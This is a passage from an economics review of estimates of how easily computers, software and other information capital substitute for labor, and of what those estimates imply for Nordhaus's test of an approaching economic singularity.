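Nordhaus notes that σ appears to have been higher in recent decades, whether or not his regressions include a trend. Gechert and colleagues find that estimates rise by about 0.004 for each year that the data are more recent. At that pace, they calculate, estimates would take about 175 years to reach one.

*On the Elasticity of Substitution between Labor and ICT and IP Capital* (2026) also finds that the elasticity for all capital is rising, though it is still below one. Vahagn Jerbashian calculates it from separate estimates for different kinds of capital. The working-paper version covers nine European countries from 1996 to 2020.

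*Isoelastic Elasticity of Substitution Production Functions* finds the opposite for the United States. It drops the assumption that σ is constant and estimates that σ was between 0.8 and 0.9 from 1948 to the 1980s and then went into a long decline. Feder and Antonelli (2026) conclude that σ varies over time and between countries.

The direction of change matters because Nordhaus's singularity requires σ to stay above one. If σ is changing, its average over the past 70 years is weak evidence of whether it will stay there, and existing studies disagree on whether it is rising or falling in the United States.

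### From all capital to information capital

The estimates for all capital apply directly to the version of the growth model in which computers and other capital form a bundle that then combines with labor. If σ is below one, as these estimates indicate, better computers alone cannot keep income per person growing in that version.

If computers instead replace labor directly but buildings and ordinary machines do not, σ for all capital is an average of very different relationships. *Capital Composition and the Decline of the Labor Share* summarizes a study of 16 countries over two centuries that finds that buildings complement labor and machinery substitutes for it. Jerbashian likewise finds that information technology and intellectual property together are gross substitutes for labor, while traditional capital is a gross complement.

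A calculation with the earlier nested production function shows how little can be learned from the average. Information capital and labor together produce work, which combines with ordinary capital at an elasticity of 0.5. The table gives the elasticity an economist would measure between all capital and labor if the rental prices of both kinds of capital changed by the same percentage. In the middle column, labor receives 60 percent of income and information capital receives 4 percent, which is a tenth of all capital income. In the last column, labor receives 50 percent and information capital receives 20 percent.

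| Elasticity between information capital and labor | All capital and labor, information capital at 4% of income | All capital and labor, information capital at 20% of income |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.58 | 0.79 |
| 1.5 | 0.66 | 1.07 |
| 2 | 0.73 | 1.36 |
| 3 | 0.89 | 1.93 |

If information capital's share is 4 percent, raising its elasticity from 0.5 to 2 increases the measured average by only 0.23. The confidence interval in the meta-analysis is 0.6 wide, so even a perfect method applied to the same data could not distinguish these cases. The last column shows that the average can also rise above one because information capital has become a larger part of the economy, even if the underlying elasticities have not changed. This could explain a rise like the one Jerbashian finds.

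Estimates above one are just as hard to interpret. Karabarbounis and Neiman's estimate of 1.25 is based on a correlation across countries between declines in average investment prices and declines in labor's share. Eden and Gaggl argue that this correlation comes from differences in how much countries invest in information and communications technology. Countries that invested more in it had larger declines in both. If Eden and Gaggl are right, the correlation is evidence about how well computers replace labor, but it provides almost no evidence about capital as a whole.

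The review *AI and jobs* warns that an economy-wide elasticity may differ substantially from the one between AI and labor in a particular firm or industry. Even a precise estimate for all capital would therefore not establish how easily AI substitutes for labor in that firm or industry.

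## What prices and shares of information capital show

The price of information capital has fallen for decades relative to the price of other capital. σ appears to be above one if firms respond by spending a larger share of their capital budgets on information capital, and below one if that share shrinks. Nordhaus applied this reasoning to American asset data that go back to 1929.

### The formula

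Let K be information capital, M other capital and p the price of K relative to M. If s is information capital's share of the value of all capital, then

$$\frac{s}{1-s} = p\,\frac{K}{M}$$

By the definition of σ, a one percent fall in p raises K/M by σ percent. The log of the share ratio therefore changes by (1 − σ) times the change in the log of the relative price, which gives

$$\sigma = 1 - \frac{\Delta \ln\left[s/(1-s)\right]}{\Delta \ln p}$$

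Suppose that computers make up 10 percent of a firm's capital and that their relative price falls by 20 percent. Then σ is about 1.5 if their share rises to 11 percent and about 0.5 if it falls to 9 percent.

In the 2017 draft, Nordhaus prints the formula without the "1 −" and with p/(1 − p) in place of p. This version cannot be right, because p/(1 − p) has no meaning for a relative price, which can exceed one, and without the "1 −" every asset with a falling price and a rising share would have a negative elasticity.

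The mistake seems to be only in the printed formula. According to the draft's other tables, information-processing equipment fell from 4.5 to 3.7 percent of private assets between 1990 and 2012, while its quantity roughly tripled relative to all capital. Its relative price must then have fallen by about three quarters. With these figures, the corrected formula gives a σ of 0.85, while omitting the "1 −" would give 0.15. Nordhaus reports 1.03 for 1989–2000 and 0.71 for 2000–2015, so 0.85 is about what one would expect for the two periods together.

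### Nordhaus's estimates

These are his results for the main kinds of information capital:

| Asset | 1965–1989 | 1989–2000 | 2000–2015 | 1929–2015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information-processing equipment | 1.70 | 1.03 | 0.71 | 1.57 |
| Computers | 1.33 | 1.05 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| Communication equipment | 2.05 | 1.08 | 0.60 | 1.63 |
| Intellectual property | 2.24 | 6.98 | 1.28 | 3.46 |
| Software | 2.65 | 3.64 | 1.25 | 1.00 |
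| Research and development | 2.96 | 387.32 | 1.93 | 4.92 |

Nordhaus concludes that information capital has been an elastic substitute in production, but that the elasticity of substitution (σ) for information-processing equipment may have fallen below one since 2000. The decline began before 2000. The estimate for this equipment was 4.62 in 1948–1965 and has been lower in each period since. The decline matters more than the long-run average of 1.57 because explosive growth would require σ to stay above one.

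The high early values may also have little to do with prices. Firms that bought their first computer in 1960 were buying a product that did not exist before World War II, but the formula counts all of that spending as a response to cheaper equipment. The two entries of exactly 1.00 for 1929–2015 look like artifacts, since there were no computers or software in 1929. Software's other entries are all well above one.

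The entry of 387 for research and development shows how the method fails when prices barely move. The formula divides by the change in the log price, so the result becomes enormous as that change approaches zero. For example, if research and development rose from 2.8 to 3.2 percent of assets, an elasticity of 387 would mean that its relative price fell by less than 0.04 percent in eleven years. If the price had risen by that amount instead, the formula would have given −385. For research by businesses alone, the result for the same period is negative, and Nordhaus doesn't print the number.

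### A comparison with other capital, not with labor

All these estimates describe how firms divide their capital between information capital and other capital such as buildings, trucks and machine tools. The formula does not include labor, so what the estimates imply about labor depends on how the inputs combine.

If information capital and ordinary capital first form a bundle, which then combines with labor, the formula measures only the elasticity of substitution between the two kinds of capital. Growth per person could then stop even with a measured elasticity of 1.57.

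If information capital instead replaces labor directly, its ratio to ordinary capital does depend on how easily it replaces labor, but also on wages, which the formula leaves out. Suppose the elasticity between information capital and labor is 1.5, and their combined output has an elasticity of 0.5 with ordinary capital. Information capital receives 4 percent of income and labor 60 percent. Each year, information capital gets 5 percent cheaper and wages rise 2 percent, both relative to the cost of ordinary capital. Information capital then grows about 9 percent a year relative to ordinary capital, and nearly 2 points of that growth come from firms replacing increasingly expensive workers. Using the formula means attributing all 9 points to cheaper information capital, which gives a σ of 1.8 instead of 1.5.

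### Two positive signals and their dates

Nordhaus also used shares directly as signs of an approaching singularity. Only two of his six tests were positive: capital's share of income was rising, and so was the share of information assets in the capital stock. He projected both trends forward until the shares reached 80 percent, the level at which growth passes 20 percent a year in his simulation.

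For capital's share of income, he used a trend of 0.47 percentage points a year since 2000 and arrived at the year 2100, give or take 20 years. This implies a starting share of about 40 percent in 2015. But the table behind the trend describes its coefficients as breaks in an earlier trend. If so, the slope after the break is the sum of the two coefficients, and the dates move later:

| Break in trend | Whole economy: points a year | Year share reaches 80% | Non-farm business: points a year | Year share reaches 80% |
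|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 0.45 | 2104 | 0.32 | 2140 |
| 1990 | 0.16 | 2265 | 0.06 | after 2600 |

Both cases in the table use an assumed starting share of 40 percent. Using 2000 instead of 1990 as the break changes the date by more than a century, so the 20-year margin is far too narrow.

Nordhaus says only that the share of information assets would not reach 80 percent within the next century. Information-processing equipment and intellectual property together rose from 4.6 percent of private assets in 1960 to 9.1 percent in 1990 and 10.1 percent in 2012. If the share kept growing at its 1960–2012 average of 1.5 percent a year, it would reach 80 percent around 2150. However, a share cannot grow at a constant rate indefinitely, because it would eventually exceed 100 percent. In a CES function with steadily falling prices, the ratio s/(1 − s), where s is the share, grows at a constant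 rate instead, which puts the date around 2230. Most of the increase came before 1990, and if the ratio kept growing at its rate since then, the share would take almost 700 years to reach 80 percent.

Information capital's share of capital income can also exceed its share of the capital stock. Computers wear out in a few years, so they have to earn much more per dollar of value each year than buildings do. If information assets made up 10 percent of the capital stock and earned 30 percent of their value a year before depreciation, while other assets earned 10 percent, information assets would account for a quarter of all capital income.

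Extrapolation would give too late a date even in an economy heading for a singularity. In the earlier worked example with σ at 1.25, capital's share rises from 10 to 26 percent in the first 50 years and reaches 80 percent in year 118. A straight-line extrapolation of the share from those 50 years would put the 80 percent mark in year 219, and extending the ratio s/(1 − s) at its past growth rate would put it in year 156. Nordhaus's dates are therefore weak evidence that a singularity is a century away, although they show that nothing in the data up to 2015 looked like the final stage.

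### Consumer spending

In the two-good consumer model, easy substitution toward information goods can speed up growth but cannot by itself cause a singularity. To test for such substitution, Nordhaus regressed the change in spending share on the change in relative price across 89 categories of American consumption. The coefficient equals one minus the elasticity, so a positive coefficient means demand is inelastic.

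| Period | Coefficient | t-statistic | Implied elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1929–1948 | 0.25 | 1.10 | 0.75 |
| 1948–1969 | 0.90 | 2.59 | 0.10 |
| 1969–1990 | 0.06 | 0.37 | 0.94 |
| 1990–2013 | −0.17 | −1.58 | 1.17 |
| All four periods pooled | 0.19 | 2.10 | 0.81 |
| 1929–2012 as one period | 0.44 | 2.04 | 0.56 |

Overall, demand was inelastic. Categories with falling prices lost a little of their share of spending. Nordhaus estimates that this slowed consumption growth by only about 0.1 percentage points a year. But the result comes mainly from the decades after the Second World War. Since 1990 the estimated elasticity has been above one, though not significantly.

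The regressions assume that higher incomes don't raise spending faster in categories with rising prices than in others. This is doubtful for medical care, which has become relatively expensive and which people spend more on as they get richer. If higher incomes explain part of the growth in spending on such categories, demand is more elastic than these figures suggest.

Data on six information-technology categories give no clearer answer. Between 1990 and 2012 all six became relatively cheaper, but only three gained share. The price-and-share formula gives an elasticity of 1.2 for information equipment, 0.8 for video equipment, 5.6 for internet services and −0.9 for photographic equipment. The last two figures reflect the arrival of the internet and the camera phone more than changes in price.

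### Shares and prices since 2015

Nordhaus's data end in 2015. More recent figures are available for investment. *Private Fixed Investment* (2019), from the Bureau of Economic Analysis, explains that investment includes replacements for worn-out assets and so gives computers more weight than they have in the capital stock.

The table's figures for spending on information-processing equipment and software from 2000 to 2015 are from DBnomics' *Private fixed investment in information processing equipment and software*, which republishes official data. The later figures are from the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Private fixed investment*. The price is spending divided by real investment, which is from either DBnomics' series or the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Real gross private domestic investment*.

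| Year | Investment, billions of dollars | Share of GDP | Price (2017 = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 451 | 4.4% | – |
| 2007 | 517 | 3.6% | 136.5 |
| 2015 | 679 | 3.7% | 105.8 |
| 2024 | 1,194 | 4.1% | 92.8 |
| 2025 | 1,381 | 4.5% | 92.8 |

The price index for information equipment and software has hardly changed since 2020, when it was 93.1. But other prices rose, so their price still fell by about 32 percent relative to the overall GDP price level between 2015 and 2024. Given that fall and the rise in their share from 3.7 to 4.1 percent, the formula gives a σ of about 1.25, compared with 1.1 for 2007–2015.

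These estimates depend heavily on which first and last years are chosen. If the first period began in 2000, at the height of the dot-com boom, the share would have fallen along with the price, and σ would be below one. If the second period ended in 2025, σ would be about 1.5. The comparison here is also with GDP, whereas Nordhaus compared information capital with other capital.

A comparison closer to his gives a lower σ. Private fixed assets grew from $51.9 trillion in 2020 to $70.3 trillion in 2024, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Changes in Net Stock of Produced Assets*. Investment in information equipment and software was 1.7 percent of that value in both years. The quantity of assets could not have grown 35 percent in four years, so their average price must have risen a lot, while the price of information equipment and software stayed flat. The relative price of information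 equipment and software therefore fell while its share stayed constant, which implies a σ of about one.

The pattern after 2015 therefore changes the conclusion only slightly. It makes an elasticity somewhat above one a little more plausible for equipment and software together, but it does not show information capital coming to dominate the capital stock. The Federal Reserve's *Financial Accounts of the United States* (2026) shows that structures still made up 80 percent of all fixed assets, including the government's, in the third quarter of 2025. All equipment and intellectual property made up the other 20 percent.

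### Quiggin's knife-edge

Ten years before Nordhaus's first draft, the Australian economist John Quiggin drew a conclusion from the share of information technology. In *The singularity and the knife-edge*, written as John Q (2005), he described two possible results of ever-cheaper computing. Computers might go on doing mostly the same things at almost no cost, and their contribution to growth would then shrink to nothing. Or digital technology might take over one activity after another, as it had in photography and music, and each would then improve as fast as computers do.

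Which of these happens depends on whether the elasticity of demand for computation is below or above one. Growth stays at around 3 percent only if the elasticity is very close to one, which is why Quiggin calls this a knife-edge. In 2005 he thought it was slightly above one, because information technology's share of investment had risen significantly. In *The singularity and the knife-edge* (2026), a repost of a review that repeats the argument, Quiggin says the elasticity has been so close to one for decades that information technology's share of the economy has stayed broadly constant.

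Investment data support this only for the period since 2000, when business spending on information equipment and software moved between roughly 3.4 and 4.5 percent of GDP. In 1955, it was only about 0.7 percent. Dividing this category's contribution to investment growth by its own growth rate (both from DBnomics) implies that it made up about 5 percent of private fixed investment in 1960, 15 percent in 1984 and 22 percent in 2024.

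Quiggin also suggests why the elasticity might be close to one. In problems like weather forecasting, each equal improvement in performance may take a constant multiple of the computation needed for the one before. Suppose the value of Q computations is a ln Q, where a is a constant. One more computation is then worth a/Q, and users buy until this equals the price. Total spending is therefore a at any price, so the elasticity is one. This assumes a fixed set of problems. New uses for computers increase a, which raises spending even though the elasticity for each use is still one.

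For the same reason, a constant share does not prove that σ is one. If the relative price of information capital falls 5 percent a year and new uses raise the share ratio by 2 percent a year, the share stays constant when σ is 0.6. Inferring σ from prices and shares therefore requires separating the effect of cheaper computing from the effect of new uses.

### Quality-adjusted prices

A new computer may cost as much as last year's model but be twice as fast. Statisticians try to count such an improvement as a fall in price, but they miss some of it. Nordhaus reports that in 2016 the US Bureau of Labor Statistics made no explicit quality adjustment for cell phones, although phones by then had cameras good enough to replace separate ones costing $100 or more.

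Improvements that the price data miss don't affect the share, since spending is the same however one divides it into price and quantity. They only cause the data to understate the fall in price. As long as the measured relative price does fall, the estimate of σ is too far from one, but on the correct side of it. If the price of information-processing equipment had fallen twice as fast (in logs) as the official data show for 2000–2015, σ would be 0.86 instead of 0.71.

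This error affects estimates of σ more than the predicted date of a singularity. The ratio s/(1 − s) grows at σ − 1 times the rate at which the relative price falls. For a given trend in the share, a faster true price decline implies a σ closer to one but also faster improvement in information capital, and the two effects offset each other. The trend in the share already reflects both effects, and economists can observe it without adjusting for quality.

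Nordhaus looked for signs of large hidden improvements in business equipment. If airlines were getting much better computers than the statistics record, their productivity would seem to rise without explanation. He found no general acceleration in productivity outside the computer industry between 1987 and 2014.

### Why an investment boom says little about σ

The method works only if prices fall because technology improves and firms then respond to the lower prices. In a boom, firms buy more for other reasons, which may include expected demand, new uses or fear of falling behind competitors. These purchases raise the share whatever σ is. Heavy demand can also push prices up, so price and share rise together and the formula gives a negative elasticity.

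According to the Bureau of Economic Analysis, investment in computers and related equipment rose 51 percent, from $179 billion in 2024 to $271 billion in 2025. This increase accounted for nearly three quarters of the growth in investment in all information-processing equipment. Yet computers did not become cheaper. The Bureau's *Private fixed investment, chained price index* rose from 97.8 in 2021 to 102.1 in 2024 and 103.7 in 2025.

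If spending on other investment rose 5 percent in 2025 and its prices rose 3 percent, the formula gives computers an elasticity of about 28. If those prices rose only 1.5 percent, it gives about −430. Replacing the official price index with Epoch AI's estimate that chip performance per dollar improves by 49 percent a year lowers the first figure to 1.9. That value is at least possible, but the calculation still assumes that the whole boom was a response to that year's prices.

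Quiggin asks whether demand will grow fast enough for the companies building data centers to earn the revenue they expect. He thinks it slightly more likely that AI will transform a few fields, such as coding and mathematics, and leave most others largely unaffected, in which case most of the money invested would be lost. The dot-com boom ended similarly. Investment in information equipment and software fell from $451 billion in 2000 to $389 billion in 2002, according to DBnomics, and did not pass its earlier peak until 2006.

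## Production functions estimated with information technology as an input

The price-and-share method compares computers with buildings and trucks, so it provides only weak evidence on how well computers replace workers. Several studies address this question more directly by including information technology (IT) in a production function as a separate input alongside labor and other capital. Their estimates of σ range from about 0.1 to almost 2. National data mostly give values above one, while the most detailed firm data, from France, give a value far below one.

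### Early estimates from American firms

*The Substitution of Information Technology for Other Factors of Production* (Dewan and Min, 1997) uses the trade publisher IDG/Computerworld's survey of IT spending at large American firms from 1988 to 1992. It estimates a CES-translog function, which adds squares and cross-products of the logged inputs to the CES function. The extra terms let the elasticity of substitution differ between pairs of inputs and change with the input mix.

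Dewan and Min found that IT capital was a net substitute for both labor and ordinary capital, so they expected IT's share of cost to grow over time. That prediction does not follow from the kind of elasticity they used.

### The Allen and Morishima elasticities

With three inputs, a fall in the price of IT changes the use of all three, and economists have to decide what to compare. Let η_ij be the percentage change in the use of input i when the price of input j rises by one percent and output stays fixed. Let s_j be input j's share of cost. The two common measures are then

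$$\sigma^{\text{Allen}}_{ij} = \frac{\eta_{ij}}{s_j}, \qquad \sigma^{\text{Morishima}}_{ij} = \eta_{ij} - \eta_{jj}$$

The Allen elasticity is the percentage change in the use of input i when the price of input j rises by one percent, divided by j's share of cost. The Morishima elasticity is the percentage change in the ratio of i to j after the same price increase, so it also includes the change in the use of j. The two measures are equal when there are only two inputs, so the distinction never comes up in the simple growth models.

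Suppose a firm spends 2 percent of its costs on IT, 65 percent on labor and 33 percent on other capital. When IT becomes one percent cheaper, the firm buys 0.6 percent more of it and uses 0.03 percent less labor. The Allen elasticity between labor and IT is 0.03/0.02, or 1.5, which looks like easy substitution. But the firm's spending on IT falls by about 0.4 percent, because the extra purchases do not make up for the lower price. The Morishima elasticity is 0.03 + 0.6 = 0.63, which is below one, as it should be when IT loses share relative to labor.

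In the same example, the firm has to use 0.02 percent more of its other capital to keep output constant. IT and other capital are therefore complements by Allen's measure (−1.1) and substitutes by Morishima's (0.58).

Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, in *Information Technology Substitution Revisited*, make this objection to Dewan and Min and to later studies that inferred a growing IT share from Allen elasticities. They add that with three or more inputs, only the sign of an Allen elasticity is meaningful, not its size. The Morishima elasticity does show how relative shares change, and the dividing line is again one. It has two values for each pair of inputs, depending on which input's price changes. The value relevant to explosive growth is the one for a change in the price of IT.

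Zhang and colleagues estimated both measures for 59 American industries from 1998 to 2009, again with a CES-translog function. When the price of ordinary capital changes, the Morishima elasticity between IT and ordinary capital averages 1.19. When the price of IT changes, the elasticity is between zero and one in all 12 industry groups. They conclude that cheaper IT leads firms to use more of it but is unlikely to change IT's share of input costs.

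The estimated production function is fragile, though. In the first round of estimation, it implied for about 30 percent of the observations that adding more of some input would reduce output. Zhang and colleagues then drew 10,000 sets of parameters at random and kept those that avoided this problem in at least 70 percent of observations, since no set avoided it in all of them. The function also has no time trend, so any general progress in how industries use computers affects the estimates of the other parameters. The study gives good reason to distrust the Allen elasticities in earlier work, but only modest evidence that σ is below one.

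### Routine and non-routine labor

A longer period makes it easier to see whether information capital's share of income rises as it becomes abundant. Eden and Gaggl (2017), in *On the Welfare Implications of Automation*, used American data from 1967 to 2013. They defined information and communication technology (ICT) as computers, communication equipment and software. ICT's share of national income rose from 1.2 to 4.1 percent, while labor's fell from 63 to 57 percent.

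They also divided workers into routine and non-routine. Routine workers, such as clerks and machine operators, follow procedures that one could write down in advance. Managers, professionals and service workers are among the non-routine. Routine workers' share of income fell from 37 to 21 percent, while non-routine workers' share rose from 26 to 36 percent.

Eden and Gaggl's production function first combines ICT with non-routine labor, then combines that bundle with routine labor. Ordinary capital enters last, with an elasticity of one, which they assumed because ordinary capital's share of income had no clear trend. The elasticity is 1.43 between ICT and non-routine labor, and 8.0 between that bundle and routine labor.

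Nordhaus's singularity requires this combination, in which information capital is a gross substitute for labor and ordinary capital is not a bottleneck. However, the absence of a bottleneck is an assumption. Eden and Gaggl themselves consider the elasticity of 8.0 unrealistically high, and suggest that offshoring and trade explain part of the decline in routine workers' income. The estimate comes from a version of their model in which all workers are interchangeable. When they treated routine and non-routine workers as different inputs, the estimate was outside the range that a CES function allows, because non-routine workers had become both more numerous and better paid relative to routine workers.

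The value of 1.43 comes from a simple regression of the ratio of income shares on the ratio of quantities:

$$\ln\frac{s_{ICT}}{s_{NR}} = \text{constant} + \frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}\,\ln\frac{K_{ICT}}{L_{NR}}$$

where NR stands for non-routine labor. Eden and Gaggl fitted straight-line trends to the data before running it, so the result depends almost entirely on two growth rates. The share ratio rose about 1.9 percent a year and the quantity ratio about 6.4 percent. Dividing one by the other gives 0.30, and an exponent of 0.30 means a σ of 1.43. The published standard error is tiny, but it measures only how well one smooth line fits another.

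The regression also leaves out changes in relative productivity. If non-routine workers' productivity had grown 2 percent a year faster than that of ICT, σ would be 1.8. It would be below one only if the gap exceeded 6.4 percent a year, which is hard to believe. But if new uses for computers had by themselves raised the share ratio by 2 percent a year, σ would be slightly below one. The regression cannot separate substitution caused by lower prices from automation that would have happened anyway.

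Even with σ well above one, the fall in ICT prices has had a small effect on output so far. In Eden and Gaggl's simulation, the entire fall from 1950 to 2013 eventually raises output by about 15 percent.

Elasticities may also differ by workers' age, not just by occupation. Kim (2026), in *Substitutability between Digital and Human Capital in the Context of Aging*, found that ICT replaces older workers in South Korea, though less so over time. The effect on younger workers was not statistically significant.

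### Information capital and intellectual property in Europe

Jerbashian finds that information capital is a gross substitute for labor and that traditional capital is a gross complement. This result depends on how he divides capital into three kinds. Information and communication technology (ICT) covers computers and communication equipment. Intellectual property (IP) covers software, research and development, and organizational capital. Traditional capital covers everything else.

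In a 2024 draft, Jerbashian estimates a nested CES production function for nine European countries from 1996 to 2020, jointly with the first-order conditions for every input. He lets each input's productivity change at a constant rate. The estimated elasticity of substitution is 1.19 between labor and the bundle of ICT and IP, and 0.75 between traditional capital and the other inputs, each with a standard error of about 0.01. ICT and IP are weak complements, with an elasticity of 0.96.

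Taken at face value, these estimates imply that σ between information capital and labor is slightly above one, and that traditional capital is a bottleneck that would eventually stop growth from accelerating. Information capital now receives about 8 percent of the combined income of information capital and labor. For that share to reach 80 percent at σ = 1.19, effective information capital would have to grow about 30-billion-fold relative to effective labor. If that ratio grew 10 percent a year, this would take about 240 years.

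Jerbashian also tried a function that bundles labor with traditional capital, and estimated an elasticity of substitution between this bundle and information capital of 1.58, with a standard error of 0.14. This is the elasticity in Nordhaus's two-input model, and using the estimate there would cut the 240 years to about 110. The alternative function fits the data better than the main one by the draft's statistical measures, but it implies that the productivity of traditional capital fell by about 10 percent a year. Jerbashian prefers the main function because it agrees better with research on automation.

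Estimates for single countries vary more. The draft reports an elasticity of 1.71 for the United States, based on only 24 annual observations, and notes that the US results depend on the starting values used in the estimation. An earlier version, Jerbashian (2022), found elasticities of 1.12 for Germany, 1.29 for Japan, 1.30 for Britain, 1.76 for the United States and 1.94 for Spain, all significantly above one.

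The standard errors understate the uncertainty in σ. It is estimated jointly with the productivity trends, so an error in one affects the other, and the estimated trends are implausible. In the main version, ICT productivity rises 73 percent a year beyond what the price indexes already record, while IP productivity falls 11 percent a year. Jerbashian acknowledges that standard theory does not easily explain the negative trend.

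The income shares in the draft are a simpler check. From 1996 to 2020, the combined income of ICT and intellectual property (IP) rose from 7.1 to 9.0 percent of labor's income while their quantity grew about 4 percent a year, which suggests that they are gross substitutes for labor. But all of that gain came from IP. ICT's share of income fell from 1.2 to 0.8 percent in Europe and from 2.9 to 1.3 percent in the United States, even though its price fell 4.6 percent a year relative to output, while the price of IP fell only 0.3 percent a year. The finding of an elasticity above one therefore depends heavily on counting software and research as information capital.

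The draft puts the elasticity between labor and *all* capital at about 1.37 in 1996, higher than either of the elasticities it combines, while the article published in 2026 puts it below one and rising. The draft's own estimates and income shares support the published version, since they give 0.84 for 1996 and 0.85 for 2020 in the nested calculation used earlier for all capital and labor.

Other work on national data gives less support for easy substitution. *From Servers to Rates* (Melina and Villa 2025), an International Monetary Fund working paper, treats ICT as a separate kind of capital in a model of the American economy and finds that it has been only moderately substitutable for labor.

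### French firms

Lashkari, Bauer and Boussard (2024), in *Information Technology and Returns to Scale*, estimated the hardware and software stocks of French firms from 1995 to 2007. Their main sample has 307,504 firm-year observations. They group hardware and software into one bundle, and labor and other capital into another. The estimated σ is the elasticity of substitution between the two bundles, a setup that again matches Nordhaus's two-input model.

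They found a σ of 0.28 (standard error 0.03) overall and 0.13 for manufacturing alone. When they estimated the function separately for 22 industries, σ was never above one, and the median was also 0.13. Other versions of the function, including one that adds IT specialists as an input, gave values between 0.11 and 0.30. In a 2019 draft, Lashkari and colleagues estimated 0.39 for all industries and 0.48 for manufacturing. The exact figure is therefore sensitive to method, but it is far below one in every version.

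Software costs about the same everywhere in France, so it is cheaper relative to labor where wages are high. Lashkari and colleagues, like Raval in his work on plants, used wage differences that arise from nationwide changes in industries. Demand for labor pushed up wages in areas whose initial mix of industries included many that later grew nationally.

In a simplified version that relies on this source of variation alone, the estimate of σ is 0.57, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 0.23 to 0.90. It is imprecise because the mix of industries only weakly predicts local wages. The full estimation adds assumptions about how firms' productivity evolves over time, which produces the lower and more precise value of 0.28. Oddly, it also gives software a weight of only 4 percent within the IT bundle, which is not distinguishable from zero.

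With a σ of 0.28, the gains from cheaper computing soon run out. If IT accounts for 5 percent of a firm's costs, unlimited free IT would raise the firm's output by only about 2 percent as long as its other inputs stayed the same.

### How firm size can pass for substitution

Large French firms use more IT relative to other inputs than small firms in the same industry do. Lashkari and colleagues found this for both hardware and software, and whether they measured size by employment, sales or the number of plants. They suggest that IT helps with coordination, which becomes harder as an organization grows. Their production function therefore lets the demand for IT depend on output as well as on prices:

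$$\frac{X_I}{X_N} \propto W^{-\sigma}\; Y^{\,\varepsilon(1-\sigma)}$$

X_I is the IT bundle, X_N is the bundle of other inputs, W is the relative price of IT and Y is the firm's output. The new parameter ε, estimated at 0.43, measures the effect of firm size. With σ at 0.28, the exponent on output is 0.31, so a firm with ten times the output uses about twice as much IT per unit of other inputs at the same prices.

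An economist who leaves out firm size can mistake this effect for substitution. Suppose IT is 20 percent cheaper relative to other inputs in Paris than in a small town, and Parisian firms are twice as large. The lower price raises their use of IT relative to other inputs by 6 percent, and their size raises it by another 24 percent. If the economist attributes the whole difference in IT use to the price, σ appears to be 1.25 when it is 0.28.

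The bias can also be downward if the firms that face low IT prices are small. When Lashkari and colleagues dropped the size effect from their estimation, σ fell from 0.28 to 0.17, further below one.

Firm size can also affect the national labor share. Large firms pay a smaller share of their income to workers, and cheaper IT helps them most because they use the most of it. They cut prices and take customers from smaller firms. In the model of Lashkari and colleagues, a fall in IT prices changes firms' returns to scale as well as their input mix, and both changes affect the labor share. A 46 percent fall in IT prices raises the labor share by 1.2 percentage points within firms and lowers it by the same amount by shifting business to large firms. Someone who saw only the second effect might conclude that σ was above one and that computers were replacing workers.

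### The estimates side by side

| Study | Data | Function | Inputs compared | σ (standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dewan and Min | Large US firms, 1988–1992 | CES-translog | IT with labor and with other capital (Allen) | Positive (substitutes) |
| Zhang and colleagues | 59 US industries, 1998–2009 | CES-translog | IT with other capital, when IT's price changes (Morishima) | Between 0 and 1 |
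| Eden and Gaggl | US economy, 1967–2013 | Nested CES | ICT (with software) and non-routine labor | 1.43 (0.01, on smoothed data) |
| Jerbashian, 2024 draft | Nine European countries, 1996–2020 | Nested CES | ICT and IP with labor | 1.19 (0.01) |
| Same | Same | Nested CES | ICT and IP with all other inputs | 1.58 (0.14) |
| Same | US economy, 1997–2020 | Nested CES | ICT and IP with labor | 1.71 (0.13) |
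| Lashkari and colleagues | French firms, 1995–2007 | CES with size effect | Hardware and software with all other inputs | 0.28 (0.03) |

### Why the French and European results differ

The French and European estimates are furthest apart at 0.28 and 1.58. Both figures are elasticities of substitution between information capital and a bundle of labor and other capital. Within that bundle, Lashkari and colleagues assume an elasticity of one, and Jerbashian estimates 0.99. The nesting of inputs is therefore practically the same in both studies and cannot explain the gap.

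Firm size explains little of the difference in estimates of σ. In Lashkari and colleagues' data, French output rose 19 percent between 1995 and 2007, while the relative price of IT fell 46 percent on one of their price series. If every firm had grown by 19 percent, leaving out size would have raised a national estimate of σ only from 0.28 to about 0.37. The shift of business toward large firms would raise it somewhat further.

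An economy can also substitute more easily than a single firm, since customers can switch to firms that use a lot of IT. When firm size has no effect, the appendix to Lashkari and colleagues leads to the same kind of formula that Oberfield and Raval use for plants, in which the economy's σ is a weighted average of the firms' σ and the elasticity of demand for their products. If half of all production comes from firms that spend 2 percent of their costs on IT, half comes from firms that spend 8 percent, and the demand elasticity is 4, the economy's σ is 0.35. To reach 1.19, let alone 1.58, IT's share of cost would have to vary between firms by more than twice its average.

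The definition of information capital matters more. Jerbashian's includes research and organizational capital, which the French study leaves out, and IP accounts for about four fifths of the income from his information capital. Evidence from South Korea also suggests that software substitutes for labor more easily than hardware does. In a draft of *Is Software Eating the World?*, Aum and Shin (2022) used data on firms and their establishments to estimate elasticities of 0.5 between equipment and labor and 1.7 between software and labor. A later version gives 0.6 and 1.6.

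However, the Korean results make the French ones harder to explain. Lashkari and colleagues identify σ mainly from how much software firms use per worker, and they still get a value far below one. The two firm-level studies get different results for software itself, so neither the definition nor the use of firm data can be the whole explanation.

The remaining differences are the time horizon and the source of the price differences. Like the comparison of American plants, the French estimate misses new technology that firms everywhere can adopt, such as a better accounting program that someone writes because computing is cheap. Jerbashian's national data include the effects of such programs because they follow whole economies for 24 years, but they also include the effects of programs that would have appeared even if prices had not fallen.

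Even modest new uses of this kind could reconcile the two results. Suppose σ is 0.28 across Europe and hours worked grew by 0 to 1 percent a year. Jerbashian's income shares then fit if new uses raised the demand for information capital relative to labor by 2 to 3 percent a year at unchanged prices. If those uses were a response to cheap computing, the long-run elasticity is above one and Nordhaus's condition may hold. If they came from independent inventions, the price response is as weak as the French estimate indicates, and growth would speed up only as long as such inventions continued. None of these studies measures new uses separately from the response to prices.

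## Elasticities for AI, measured and assumed in growth forecasts

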